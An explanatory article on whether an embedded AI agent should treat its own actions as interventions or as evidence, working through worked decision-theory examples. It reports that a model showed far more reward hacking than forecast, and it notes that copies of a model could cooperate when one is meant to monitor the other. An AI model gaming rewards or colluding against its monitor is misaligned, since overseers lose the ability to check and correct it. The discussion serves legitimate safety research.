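# Should an embedded AI agent model its own actions as interventions or as evidence?

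## An agent that must include its own actions in its model of the world

In artificial intelligence and decision theory, an agent is anything that takes in observations and chooses actions. An embedded agent is part of the world it models, so its model covers its own workings too. People, robots and language models running in data centres are all embedded agents. Most of the mathematics of decision making describes an agent that stands outside its environment and acts on it through a fixed channel, so that an action is simply an input to the environment. An embedded agent's action is also an event in the world, with causes that the agent's model may cover, so the action can carry information about those causes.

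Philosophers have argued since 1969 about whether the agent should use that information when it decides what to do. That year, Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem, in which someone has already acted on a forecast of the agent's choice. The question now matters in engineering too, because developers train large models to predict actions and observations together and then let those models act.

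### Outside the world and inside it

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) uses two characters to explain the difference between an agent outside its environment and one inside it. Alexei plays a video game that he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller. He can treat the game as a function from button presses to pixels, work out what each input would do and pick the best. He doesn't have to think about himself, because he isn't in the game. Emmy lives inside the environment she is trying to improve. Her choice of action is part of that environment, and she will take only one of the actions she considers, so it is unclear what it means for her to compare that action with the others.

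Standard reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards, puts the agent in Alexei's position. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) describes the usual loop. The agent keeps a history of its observations and actions, and a rule called a policy maps that history to its next action. The environment then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action, and the agent gets a new observation.

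The environment's half of this loop is a family of distributions, one for each action. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, write the family as P_a and trace it to the decision theorist Leonard Savage. The action a selects which distribution applies and is not itself assigned a probability. A policy may choose actions at random, but those probabilities are part of the agent's design, not its beliefs about the world. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of a universal learner, treats actions the same way. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare it to someone playing a video game who doesn't think that the game is computing the player.

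This picture is accurate enough for a chess program, according to Everitt and colleagues. It becomes inaccurate when the environment contains information about the agent that the agent lacks, such as a fault in its hardware or someone's prediction of what it will do. The agent can then view its action both as the output it selected and as a consequence of conditions in the world. In their example, looking at cat pictures online may be both a way to procrastinate and evidence of bad air in the room.

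### Three ways to treat an action

The cat example is enough to introduce the basic concepts if we add an outcome the person cares about. Suppose stale air makes people more likely to browse and more likely to get a headache.

A joint distribution gives a probability to every combination of the variables' values, which here are stale or fresh air, browsing or working, and headache or no headache. The conditional probability P(headache | browsing) is the joint probability of browsing and headache divided by the probability of browsing. In a causal graph, each variable is a node, each direct influence is an arrow, and the arrows never form a loop. Each node has a probability that depends only on the nodes whose arrows point at it. Multiplying these probabilities gives the joint distribution, here P(air) × P(browsing | air) × P(headache | air, browsing). Stale air is a confounder, meaning a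 common cause of the action and the outcome. Expected utility is the sum, over all possible outcomes, of each outcome's probability times its utility (how much the agent values it).

The dispute is about which probability should go into that sum. Conditioning treats the action like any other observed event:

P(outcome | action) = Σ P(outcome | hidden state, action) × P(hidden state | action)

The sum runs over the possible hidden states, in this case the condition of the air. Intervention, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl writes with a "do-operator", sets the action from outside the model and cuts the links from its usual causes:

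P(outcome | do(action)) = Σ P(outcome | hidden state, action) × P(hidden state)

The statistician Philip Dawid uses a regime indicator F, a label for how the action comes about:

P(outcome | F = action), where F has no probability of its own

Conditioning and intervention differ only in the last factor. A person who conditions on browsing becomes more confident that the air is stale, and so expects a headache, while a person who treats browsing as an intervention doesn't change their opinion of the air. Evidential decision theory chooses the action with the highest Σ P(outcome | action) × utility(outcome). Causal decision theory uses P(outcome | do(action)) instead of P(outcome | action).

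In Everitt and colleagues' account of the central disagreement, causal decision theorists hold that an action under my control should not change my beliefs about things it doesn't affect. Evidential decision theorists reply that if the action is more likely under some hidden states than others, it is evidence about those states, regardless of the causal relationship between them.

Dawid (2020), in *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality*, does not assign a probability to the agent's own choice. In his example, someone with a headache decides whether to take aspirin, and each option has a probability distribution for how long the headache lasts. A label, F, distinguishes actions the agent sets from actions left to their usual causes, which is where most data come from. The notation does not connect those data to the case where the agent sets the action, so the analyst has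 to assume a connection and defend it.

The simplest such assumption is stability, which means that, given the action, the outcome has the same distribution however the action came about. Under stability, conditioning on the data gives the right answer. When there is a confounder like stale air, stability will usually fail. So using the regime indicator means that whoever builds the model has to justify applying either of the two numbers, since the indicator doesn't really supply a third.

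### Why learned policies make this practical

A learned policy is one that developers obtain by training, usually by adjusting the numerical weights of a neural network, instead of writing the rule down. The training often produces a model of the world in the same network. Zhu describes the two as factors of one joint distribution. With h for the history, a for the action and o for the next observation,

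p(o, a | h) = π(a | h) × p(o | h, a)

where π is the policy and the other factor describes how the world responds. A language model that learns to predict text in which observations and actions alternate will learn both factors from a single objective. Nothing in that objective marks where the agent stops and the world begins.

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues at Google (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, build a theory of embedded agents on this kind of joint prediction. They call the part that predicts the agent's own actions the self-model and the part that predicts everything else the environment model. Both draw on one set of beliefs, so the agent's action can change what it expects of the world, including other agents. They allow this and have the agent plan by conditioning on its actions, partly because doing so gives agents ways to cooperate, and partly because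 today's large pretrained models estimate conditional probabilities and "do not easily allow for causal intervention".

*Shaking the foundations* (2021) gives the opposite instruction. A sequence model that acts on its own predictions may condition on its observations, but it must treat its actions as interventions. Otherwise it falls into self-delusion, forming false beliefs because it treats its own output as evidence about hidden facts. The two works disagree partly because the 2021 paper considers a model that learned from an expert who may have had information the model lacks, whereas Meulemans and colleagues consider an agent whose model covers its own behaviour.

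Learned policies also matter because other parties can predict them. How well depends a great deal on the method.

Predictions of a model's behaviour from its training data alone are still weak. In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) make such predictions without training the model. They average its internal activations over the candidate data, add that average to the activations while the model answers test questions, and measure how the answers shift. Training on one harmless-looking dataset raised a model's rate of naming pandas as its favourite animal from 13.4% to 30%, and the method forecast 25.8%. For Ronald Reagan as favourite leader, it forecast 22%, but the rate after training was 98.4%. For New York City, it forecast a rise, but the preference collapsed after training. Wang and colleagues also tried a range of strengths for the added average and kept the best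 result, which probably makes the method look more accurate than it is.

Running the finished model works much better. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took users' conversations with earlier OpenAI models, cut them off before a reply, and had a newer model write the reply. Across 60 comparisons, forecast and actual rates of misbehaviour correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Where a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecast direction was correct 84% of the time.

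However, one form of reward hacking (gaming the training signal) was 21 times as common in GPT-5.4 as forecast. For that model, assuming the previous model's rates was no less accurate overall than the forecast. The large errors came mostly from differences between the simulated and real environments, which better engineering might fix.

Someone who can read a model's activations can forecast its individual decisions. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) reports that simple linear classifiers could predict with over 90% accuracy whether either of two small reasoning models would call a tool, before the model had written any of its reasoning. Shifting the activations one way or the other could also change the decision.

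Copies of an agent can also predict what it will do. Developers run many instances of one base model, and Meulemans and colleagues point out that an instance can use its model of itself to predict the others. According to Everitt and colleagues, when the stakes are high enough, even a prediction only slightly better than chance makes it matter whether the agent treats its action as an intervention or as evidence.

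### Three tests

Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, complains that decision theorists often declare one theory better than another without defining good performance. For an embedded agent with a learned policy, three tests cover most of what a developer would want to know: whether the agent predicts itself correctly, whether it gets sensible answers about actions it does not take, and whether its behaviour is safe for itself and others.

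Self-prediction matters as soon as an agent plans more than one step ahead, because a plan that relies on later actions is worthless if the agent won't take them. A language model that acts by sampling from its own predictions automatically has exactly the right probabilities for its next output. But current models seem to be poor at predicting what they would do in other situations.

*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested how well twelve model configurations predicted their own behaviour, such as abandoning a correct answer when the user pushes back. When the models saw only a description of the situation, their forecasts correlated with the measured rates at 0.04. Seeing the exact test items raised the correlation to 0.24. Asking the same question about "capable AI agents in general" gave a slightly higher correlation of 0.28, and a model's behaviour correlated at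 0.35 with other models' answers about themselves. Training a model on its own record improved its forecasts a little but also changed its behaviour, so the forecasts partly described the model as it was before training.

Other experiments produced more favourable results. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes one from 2025 in which a model trained to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations did so better than a second model trained on the first one's behavioural data. The paper still judges the overall evidence for privileged self-access to be mixed. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) concludes from similar results that models predict themselves better than they predict other models, but that this does not prove they inspect their own processing. The safest reading is probably that models can be trained to predict their own behaviour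 accurately, but that nobody should assume they will.

The test about actions not taken is harder to pass than it looks. If an agent is certain that it won't take an action, that action has probability zero, and Demski and Garrabrant note that conditioning on it means dividing zero by zero. Everitt and colleagues therefore require the agent's model to give every action some positive probability, and Meulemans and colleagues make a similar assumption. This ensures that the conditional probability is defined, but doesn't guarantee that it is reasonable.

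In a web version of their essay, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that is confident it almost always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. When it considers going right, it imagines being broken, expects terrible results and goes left, even though the right path may be perfectly good.

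An agent can gather real data by sometimes acting at random, but the same essay also gives an example where that data misleads. An agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its source code. The interviewer would reject an applicant with a settled policy of stealing, but a theft committed as a random experiment may go unpredicted and unpunished. So the results of doing something unpredictably can be a bad guide to the results of being the sort of agent that does it.

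A model can accurately predict what does happen and still fail to predict what would happen if the agent acted differently. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that amounts to a hidden coin. One action tosses the coin again, the other leaves it alone, and each time the agent gets an unreliable look at it. A model that covers every possible sequence of actions needs infinitely many states, because each further look at an undisturbed coin can change the odds. But the agent in the example never leaves the coin alone more than twice in a row, so a joint model of agent and environment needs only finitely many states to predict everything that will ever happen between them. That joint model cannot predict what ten looks at the same coin would show. Baltieri and colleagues warn that a compact model learned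 from an agent's own behaviour may have the same gap.

An observer judges an agent's safety from outside the agent's decision. *Embedded vs. External Decision Problems*, a forum post, distinguishes between an agent that uses a decision theory to make choices and an observer who uses one to evaluate agents. The observer avoids the division by zero because they can compare whole policies, including ones an agent would never follow.

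This position creates several dangers. Demski and Garrabrant point out that a predictor can steer an agent by choosing which forecast to share with it. An agent that mistakes its own output for evidence may act on facts it has made up. Even correct reasoning can be unsafe for other people. For example, two copies of a model may cooperate because each expects the other to choose as it does, which is welcome in a negotiation but much less so when one copy's job is to monitor the other.

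## Choosing a treatment from other patients' records: the do-operator and the regime indicator

The simplest case involves only records of what other people did, with no copies or predictors. Someone at a hospital has to decide whether to give a new patient a drug. The hospital has records of earlier patients, but their doctors chose the drug more often for the sicker ones. *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* (Dawid and Musio, 2021) uses a case like this to explain confounding. Even if two treatments work equally well, the one that doctors prefer for sicker patients will have worse results.

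Suppose half the patients are severe cases and half are mild. The doctors treat 80% of the severe cases and 20% of the mild ones. A severe patient recovers with probability 0.5 with the drug and 0.3 without it, and a mild patient with probability 0.9 with the drug and 0.7 without it. So the drug adds 0.2 to everybody's chance of recovery. For 1,000 patients, the expected counts are:

| | Got the drug | Of these, recovered | No drug | Of these, recovered |
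|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 400 | 200 | 100 | 30 |
| Mild | 100 | 90 | 400 | 280 |
| All | 500 | 290 | 500 | 310 |

### Conditioning: 0.58 against 0.62

Someone who reads only the bottom row will find that 58% of treated patients recovered, against 62% of untreated ones. Conditioning gives the same numbers. With T for treatment (1 for the drug, 0 for none),

P(severe | T = 1) = (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.8

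P(recovery | T = 1) = 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.58

P(recovery | T = 0) = 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.62

These numbers are correct as forecasts, but using them to choose a treatment is a mistake. If a clerk pulls a file at random and sees that the patient got the drug, 0.58 is the right probability of recovery.

Dawid and Musio illustrate the difference with a lawsuit in which more than 3,000 women claimed that Pfizer's drug Lipitor had given them diabetes. Forecasting what will happen to a woman who has started taking Lipitor is an ordinary statistical task. Advising a woman who is still considering it is harder, because wanting a treatment may be a sign of poor health, so the adviser has to separate the drug's effect from whatever prompted the wish to take it.

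Gonzalez-Soto, Sucar and Escalante (2019) write in *Von Neumann-Morgenstern and Savage Theorems for Causal Decision Making* that the classical theorems about rational choice use P(consequence | action) and so rely only on associations. They repeat Pearl's warning that a person who reasoned this way might stop going to the doctor to avoid being diagnosed as sick. Their version of the theorems treats the decision maker's actions as interventions and uses P(consequence | do(action)).

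### Intervening: 0.70 against 0.50

The hospital's causal graph has three arrows: from severity to treatment, from severity to recovery and from treatment to recovery. The joint distribution is therefore

P(severity) × P(treatment | severity) × P(recovery | severity, treatment)

To find the effect of do(T = 1), Pearl deletes every arrow that points into treatment. That removes the middle factor, and treatment then takes the value 1 with certainty. The other two factors stay as they were. This operation is known as graph surgery, and it leaves

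P(recovery | do(T = 1)) = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.70

P(recovery | do(T = 0)) = 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.50

The recovery rates within each group are the same as before, but the weights have changed from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.5 and 0.5, because deciding to give a new patient the drug doesn't make that patient any sicker. The drug is now 20 points ahead instead of 4 points behind.

Surgery assumes that the surviving factors would stay the same if somebody else chose the treatment. This assumption about the hospital could be false. If nurses pay closer attention to patients whose doctor personally picked the drug, recovery rates may fall when an outsider picks it, even for patients of equal severity.

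It's also unclear what "setting" a variable means when there are several ways to do it. The epidemiologists Miguel Hernán and Sarah Taubman argued that the effect of obesity on mortality is undefined because it depends on whether people lose weight by diet or by exercise. Pearl (2015) replied that do(X = x) never referred to any particular method. He defines it relative to a hypothetical, minimal intervention.

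An analyst can often get from records to do-probabilities without an experiment. Pearl (1995), in *Causal diagrams for empirical research*, proposed using causal diagrams to check whether the available assumptions are enough to identify an effect from nonexperimental data. The best-known recipe is back-door adjustment. The analyst looks for every path between treatment and outcome that begins with an arrow into the treatment, and then for a set of variables Z that blocks all of these paths without including any effect of the treatment. If such a set exists,

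P(y | do(t)) = Σ P(y | t, z) × P(z)

where the sum runs over the values of Z. The hospital has one back-door path, treatment ← severity → recovery, and holding severity fixed blocks it. Putting severity in for Z gives 0.70 and 0.50 again. Adjusting for the patient's temperature on the day after treatment would be an error, because the drug may work by lowering it.

If the hospital didn't record severity, the analyst can't adjust for it and has to judge which graph is right. Gonzalez-Soto and colleagues handle this kind of uncertainty by computing the expected utility of do(action) in each candidate model and weighting the results by one's belief in each. Suppose the analyst gives probability p to the hypothesis that the doctors tossed coins and 1 − p to the hypothesis that they selected patients as described above. If they tossed coins, 0.58 and 0.62 reflect the drug's true effect. The drug's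 expected advantage is then −0.04p + 0.20(1 − p), which is positive as long as p is below 5/6. So the analyst should give the drug unless they are more than about 83% sure that the doctors chose at random.

### Dawid's version: three regimes and no surgery

Dawid's approach, set out in *Statistical Causality from a Decision-Theoretic Perspective* (2014), gives 0.70 and 0.50 without cutting any arrows. It treats the hospital as operating under one of several regimes, labelled by an indicator F. The value of F is "idle" when doctors choose as they usually do, 1 when someone gives the drug regardless, and 0 when someone withholds it regardless. Each regime has its own joint distribution over severity, treatment and recovery, and F works like a parameter that selects one.

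The records come from the idle regime, while the decision is between F = 1 and F = 0. With Y for recovery, the stability assumption that would connect them is

Y ⊥ F | T

which reads "Y is independent of F given T". Ordinary conditional independence relates random variables, and F isn't one, so Dawid uses an extended version that allows such labels. The usual rules for manipulating independence statements still work, provided that F never ends up as the quantity whose distribution is in question.

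Stability fails here. Among patients who got the drug, the recovery rate is 0.58 in the idle regime and 0.70 under F = 1. Among those who didn't, it is 0.62 in the idle regime and 0.50 under F = 0.

The augmented graph, which adds F to the causal graph as a square node with an arrow to treatment, shows why. F and severity are unrelated until one learns the treatment, which depends on both. If a patient got the drug in the idle regime, the chance that the case is severe is 0.8, but if the patient got it because somebody set F = 1, the chance is still 0.5. So for a patient who got the drug, knowing the regime changes what one should think about severity, and therefore about recovery.

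Including severity repairs the problem. Two conditions now hold:

severity ⊥ F

Y ⊥ F | (T, severity)

Dawid calls a variable with both properties a sufficient covariate. He then needs only ordinary probability and one use of each condition:

P(Y | F = 1) = Σ P(Y | severity, T = 1, F = 1) × P(severity | F = 1)

= Σ P(Y | severity, T = 1, F = idle) × P(severity | F = idle)

We can estimate every term in the last line from the records, and the line is the back-door formula. Setting F to 0 or 1 also corresponds to graph surgery, because treatment then no longer depends on severity.

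The records can't show whether the two conditions hold, because both compare the idle regime with regimes that aren't in the records. In the 2020 paper, Dawid bases the argument for such conditions on exchangeability, the judgement that swapping the members of a group around wouldn't matter. To use the bottom row of the hospital table directly, the new patient would have to be exchangeable with the treated group if given the drug and with the untreated group if not. But nobody can be comparable to both groups when 80% of one is severe and only 20% of the other is.

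Exchangeability also depends on which comparison group one picks. A person with a headache could compare it with other people's headaches or with their own earlier ones, and the two groups may give different probabilities. Dawid concludes that there is no objective distribution to discover.

### What the doctors intended

Dawid's 2020 paper also separates the treatment a patient receives from the treatment the doctors had selected, which he writes T* and calls the intention-to-treat variable. In the idle regime the two are the same. Under F = 1 or F = 0 they can differ, because someone may override the doctors. For the hospital, the recovery rates are:

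| | Given the drug | Denied the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors had selected the drug | 0.58 | 0.38 |
| Doctors had selected no drug | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| All patients | 0.70 | 0.50 |

The records contain only two of the four combinations, 0.58 and 0.62. The bottom row averages the two equally large groups to give the effects of intervention. Dawid calls treatment assignment ignorable when knowing whom the doctors selected doesn't help predict recovery once someone has fixed the treatment. Here it helps a good deal, because if given the drug, the patients the doctors selected recover at a rate of 0.58 and the rest at 0.82.

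Without recording severity, an analyst can still learn how much the drug helps the patients who actually get it. Dawid's 2014 overview gives a formula for this effect: the difference between the overall recovery rate in the idle regime and the rate when nobody gets the drug, divided by the share of patients the doctors treat. For the hospital this is (0.60 − 0.50) / 0.5 = 0.20, which matches 0.58 − 0.38 in the table. The analyst could get the no-drug rate from a trial that withheld the drug from a random sample, and the other two numbers from the hospital's ordinary records.

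The statisticians Thomas Richardson and James Robins consider T* a clear improvement on Dawid's earlier theory. *Potential outcome and decision theoretic foundations for statistical causality* (Richardson and Robins, 2023) shows that T* makes his approach essentially equivalent to their own graphs, which split the treatment node in two. One half has the value treatment would naturally have taken, and the other has the value someone imposes. They point out that Pearl's do-operator rules out observing the natural value, whereas in their approach one could, at least conceptually, observe it and override it a moment later.

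### What Dawid and Pearl disagree about

Dawid and Pearl agree on the hospital's numbers. In a footnote to the 2020 paper, Dawid says that Pearl pioneered explicit intervention variables in 1993 and then largely abandoned them "for reasons obscure to this author". Pearl (2022), in *Causation and decision*, replied that statisticians viewed causality with suspicion in the early 1990s, so he found it safer to introduce the do-operator through an intervention variable, F, with three regimes. He gave two reasons for later dropping F. First, if the original graph already contains the causal information needed to define F, adding F is clutter. Second, if the direction of the arrows doesn't come from imagining interventions, it must come from some deeper kind of judgement, which researchers should use directly.

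Pearl supports this with graphs that differ only in the direction of their arrows. Dawid, in a response later that year, uses a simpler pair, T → Y and T ← Y. Neither graph implies any independencies in observational data, but they differ in meaning once F is attached to T. F → T → Y means that Y has the same distribution given T however T came about. F → T ← Y means that no intervention on T makes any difference to Y. Pearl concludes that the graph must have had causal content before anyone added F. Dawid agrees, but says that he never proposed adding F to a purely observational graph. In his view, Pearl's graphs also have regime indicators, which Pearl just doesn't draw.

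This part of the dispute is mostly about which notation makes mistakes less likely. Pearl writes that after 37 years of using Dawid's independence notation, he still can't be sure that a list of such statements is complete, whereas he never has that doubt about a graph. Dawid thinks that people don't examine assumptions they haven't written down. Dawid's worry seems more serious for an embedded agent, because the regime is what is in doubt.

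Pearl and Dawid differ more deeply over counterfactuals. Pearl's ladder of causation has three rungs: seeing, doing and imagining. Conditioning belongs to the first and the do-operator to the second. The third covers questions about what would have happened to a particular individual if something had been different. Pearl answers these with structural equations, which make each variable an exact function of its causes and an unobserved error term. In Pearl's view, Dawid's framework can answer every question on the second rung but none on the third.

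Dawid objects that data can't settle such questions. Suppose we want to know whether a severe patient who got the drug and recovered would have recovered without it. Half of severe patients recover with the drug and 30% without it. Perhaps everyone in the 30% would also recover with the drug, in which case the drug made the difference for 40% of those who recovered after taking it. Or perhaps the two groups don't overlap, and it made the difference for all of them. Both possibilities fit any experiment anyone could run, because no patient can both take the drug and not take it. An analyst who writes down a full set of structural equations will get a single answer, but it comes from the equations and not from the data.

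Dawid (2000) made this case early, in *Causal inference without counterfactuals*, which the journal published with seven comments and a rejoinder. Richardson and Robins accept part of Dawid's case. They object to the assumption, usual among users of structural equations, that the error terms are independent of each other, because it is untestable and allows conclusions that no randomised experiment on the observed variables could establish.

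Dawid still accepts counterfactuals for some questions. He and Musio agree that a court needs them to decide whether Lipitor caused a particular woman's diabetes, and that it can usually get only a range of probabilities, like the 40% to 100% above. But the choice between treating and not treating the next severe patient depends only on comparing 0.5 with 0.3, which are the same in both stories. Pearl, however, lists personalised decision making among the things Dawid gives up, so he and Dawid don't quite agree on how much a decision maker needs.

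Pearl and Dawid also disagree about which variables should have interventions. Pearl allows do(X = x) for any variable, including those nobody can change, because he wants to be able to say that the moon causes tides. Dawid attaches F only to variables for which an intervention makes sense. Shpitser (2022), in a published comment on Dawid's paper, supports this restriction and derives some standard results without assuming that every variable can be set. His objection is that many studies aim to establish a scientific relationship, not to assist a particular decision. This objection matters less for an agent, which always has a decision to make.

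### Whole strategies as regimes

So far F has described a single treatment. In *A Formal Treatment of Sequential Ignorability*, Dawid and Constantinou (2013) let F range over whole strategies, meaning policies for treating a patient. One value of F can then be "this agent's own policy" and another "the earlier doctors".

The probability of a complete course of events again splits into action factors, P(next action | history, F), and observation factors, P(next observation | history, F). The strategy fixes the action factors, but the observation factors have to come from data, and stability now means they are the same under the strategy as in the regime that produced the data. If they are, the analyst can evaluate a strategy nobody has tried by starting from the value of each possible final outcome and working backwards, averaging over the last observation, then over the last action, and so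 on to the beginning.

Applied to the hospital, with severity included, this method gives the last column below. The middle columns show what someone would find by conditioning on treatment alone in each regime:

| Policy in force | Recovery with the drug | Recovery without it | Recovery overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier doctors | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Toss a coin | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Treat only severe cases | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
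| Treat only mild cases | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Treat everyone | 0.70 | no cases | 0.70 |
| Treat no one | no cases | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The patients and the drug are the same in every row, but the drug can appear to raise the recovery rate by 60 points or lower it by 20, depending on who gets treated. P(recovery | treated) depends on both the drug and the treatment policy in force.

So whether an agent may condition on its action depends on whether the regime that produced its data matches the regime in which it will act. If an agent is trained on the earlier doctors' records without the severity column, it learns that the recovery rate is 0.58 with the drug and 0.62 without it, concludes that the drug does harm, and treats no one. Recovery then falls from 0.60 to 0.50. If the doctors had assigned the drug by coin toss, the same reasoning would have led the agent to treat everyone.

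Training the agent on its own records makes its self-predictions accurate but doesn't solve the problem. If its policy is to treat only severe cases, it will correctly predict a recovery rate of 0.50 for patients it treats and 0.70 for the others. But if it uses those rates to choose treatments, it will stop treating anyone, and recovery will again fall to 0.50. The predictions were accurate under the old policy, but the agent changed that policy by acting on them.

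The obvious remedy is for the agent to condition on everything that went into its choice, in this case severity. Dawid and Musio likewise say that a fair comparison of doctors' treatments is possible if the analyst has the information the doctors used. But the comparison also requires both treated and untreated patients at each level of severity, and this agent has never left a severe patient untreated. Statisticians call this requirement positivity, and it will often fail for a policy that always does the same thing in the same situation.

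Matching the recorded actions isn't enough either. Dawid and Constantinou imagine a patient who happens to get exactly the treatments a strategy would have prescribed. The doctor wasn't following the strategy, and took account of unrecorded allergies and personal preferences. The patient's record looks like one the strategy would have produced, but without further assumptions there is no reason to think the two records come from the same distribution.

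### When someone can foresee the regime

Dawid gives F no probability, much as some philosophers hold that agents shouldn't assign probabilities to their own acts. The missing probability is not in itself a problem, even if other people can predict which regime the agent will choose. Dawid sometimes treats regime indicators as random to simplify a proof, and the conclusions still hold as long as they are all conditional on F.

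What a predictor threatens is the condition that severity is independent of F. Imagine that a clinic refers patients to the hospital and can tell which policy the hospital will adopt. When the clinic expects the hospital to treat everyone, it sends 80% severe cases, and when it expects the hospital to treat no one, it sends 20%. Then

P(recovery | F = treat everyone) = 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.58

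P(recovery | F = treat no one) = 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.62

Conditioning gave these same numbers at the start, and they are now correct forecasts of the hospital's results, even though every arriving patient is still better off with the drug.

If the hospital announces its policy and the clinic responds, this is ordinary causation, and the graph needs an arrow from F to severity. The right approach is much less clear if the clinic makes its forecast first, from knowledge of how the hospital makes decisions, and the patients are already in the waiting room when the hospital chooses. Dawid's 2014 overview requires any variable that exists before the treatment decision to have the same distribution under both interventions. Under that rule, the recovery rate is 0.70 if the hospital treats everyone and 0.50 if it treats no one, so it should treat everyone. Without the rule, the rates are 0.58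 and 0.62, and a hospital that cares about its recovery rate should treat no one. Regime indicators can express either answer, as can a graph with a decision-rule node, which stands for the policy itself, so the notation doesn't settle which is right. Dawid starts from the agent's free choice among actions and leaves the idea of external manipulation undefined.

This is harder for an agent with a learned policy, because it has a T* of its own, the action that its network will produce if nobody interferes. Dawid says that a decision maker typically has none, because nobody has selected a treatment for them in advance. When the agent gives the drug, one could describe that as F = idle, with training as the usual cause, or as F = 1. In the hospital, those two descriptions gave 0.58 and 0.70 for the same treatment. Pearl calls behaviour an "act" when it is seen as evidence and an "action" when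 it is seen as a choice. An agent that knows its own T* also faces a gap in its data. If its policy selects the drug, it needs to know how such patients would do without it, which for the hospital is the 0.38 that never appears in the records.

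## When the agent's own inclination carries information: the casino and the smoking lesion

The hospital's agent learned from other people's choices, but an agent may also learn something from what it is about to choose. The standard example in philosophy is the smoking lesion, set in a world where smoking doesn't cause cancer. A gene (a lesion in some versions) causes both cancer and an urge to smoke, so smokers still get cancer more often than non-smokers. Someone who knows this and would enjoy smoking is deciding whether to start.

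Suppose half of all people carry the gene, and that 80% of carriers smoke but only 20% of everyone else. Carriers get cancer with probability 0.30 and non-carriers with probability 0.05, whether or not they smoke. Then

P(cancer | smoke) = 0.8 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.25

P(cancer | abstain) = 0.2 × 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.10

P(cancer | do(smoke)) = P(cancer | do(abstain)) = 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.175

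Suppose the pleasure of smoking is worth 1 and cancer is worth −100. Someone who conditions on the action calculates an expected value of −24 for smoking and −10 for abstaining, so they abstain. Someone who treats the action as an intervention calculates −16.5 for smoking and −17.5 for abstaining, so they smoke.

Abstaining looks like a mistake here, because the person gives up a pleasure without preventing cancer. Vassend (2022), in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, calls abstaining irrational and attributes the recommendation to a "naive" evidential theory that uses conditional probabilities uncritically. Stern (2021), in *An Interventionist's Guide to Exotic Choice*, adds that the evidential case for abstaining holds only if smoking and cancer are still correlated given everything the person knows. Most defenders of evidential decision theory have therefore tried to show that this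 knowledge removes the correlation.

### The tickle defence

The philosopher Ellery Eells argued in 1982 that a person in this position can usually feel the urge to smoke (the "tickle") and should condition on that too. If the gene affects smoking only by producing the urge, then among people who feel it, smokers and non-smokers are equally likely to carry the gene.

To put numbers on this, suppose 90% of carriers and 10% of non-carriers feel the urge, and that seven in eight people with the urge smoke, against one in eight without it. This gives the same smoking rates as before. The probabilities of cancer are:

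| | Smokes | Abstains |
|---|---|---|
| Feels the urge | 0.275 | 0.275 |
| Doesn't feel it | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| Everyone | 0.25 | 0.10 |

A person who feels the urge already has evidence of the lesion, and abstaining doesn't change that evidence. Given the urge, smoking is worth −26.5 and abstaining −27.5, so the evidential agent smokes after all.

The defence fails if the gene also affects how people respond to the urge. Suppose that among those who feel it, 95% of carriers give in but only 60% of non-carriers do. Then the probability of cancer is 0.28 for those who give in and 0.18 for those who resist, and the evidential agent abstains again. Stern, in *The Chances of Choices*, describes a similar failure in Newcomb's problem, where the predictor considers both people's inclinations and whether they follow through on them.

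The tickle defence also fails if the agent can't observe its urge. Knowing that people in general have urges doesn't help, because the bottom row of the table still applies. Even fairly good introspection helps only a little. If the agent's reading of its own urge is right 80% of the time, and it reads "urge", the probability of cancer is 0.27 if it smokes and 0.15 if it abstains, so the gap shrinks only from 15 percentage points to 12. Language models forecast their own behaviour badly in the experiments described earlier, so a developer shouldn't count on the tickle defence to make an evidential agent behave sensibly.

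In the smoking lesion, the urge affects only the agent's forecast, because smoking is better by 1 whatever the urge indicates about the gene. In some other problems, the inclination should change the choice itself.

### A casino that exploits its customers' inclinations

Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl, in *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders* (2015), imagine a casino with two models of slot machine. The casino has found that two things together predict which machine a customer will go for: whether the customer is drunk and whether the machines are blinking. The customers don't know this. Each factor is present half the time, independently of the other, and the machines can sense drunkenness and adjust their odds. The probabilities of winning are:

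| Situation | Machine 1 | Machine 2 | Customer is inclined to play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sober, not blinking | 0.10 | 0.50 | Machine 1 |
| Sober, blinking | 0.50 | 0.10 | Machine 2 |
| Drunk, not blinking | 0.40 | 0.20 | Machine 2 |
| Drunk, blinking | 0.20 | 0.40 | Machine 1 |

Customers always drift towards the worse machine, and an observer would see them win 15% of the time on either one. To check that the machines pay out at least 30% of the time, as the law requires, state inspectors pay random customers to play a randomly chosen machine. These customers win exactly 30% of the time on each, so the casino passes.

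So P(win | machine) is 0.15 for both machines and P(win | do(machine)) is 0.30 for both. Neither number gives a player a reason to prefer either machine. Yet a player who always picked the machine they weren't inclined to play would win 45% of the time.

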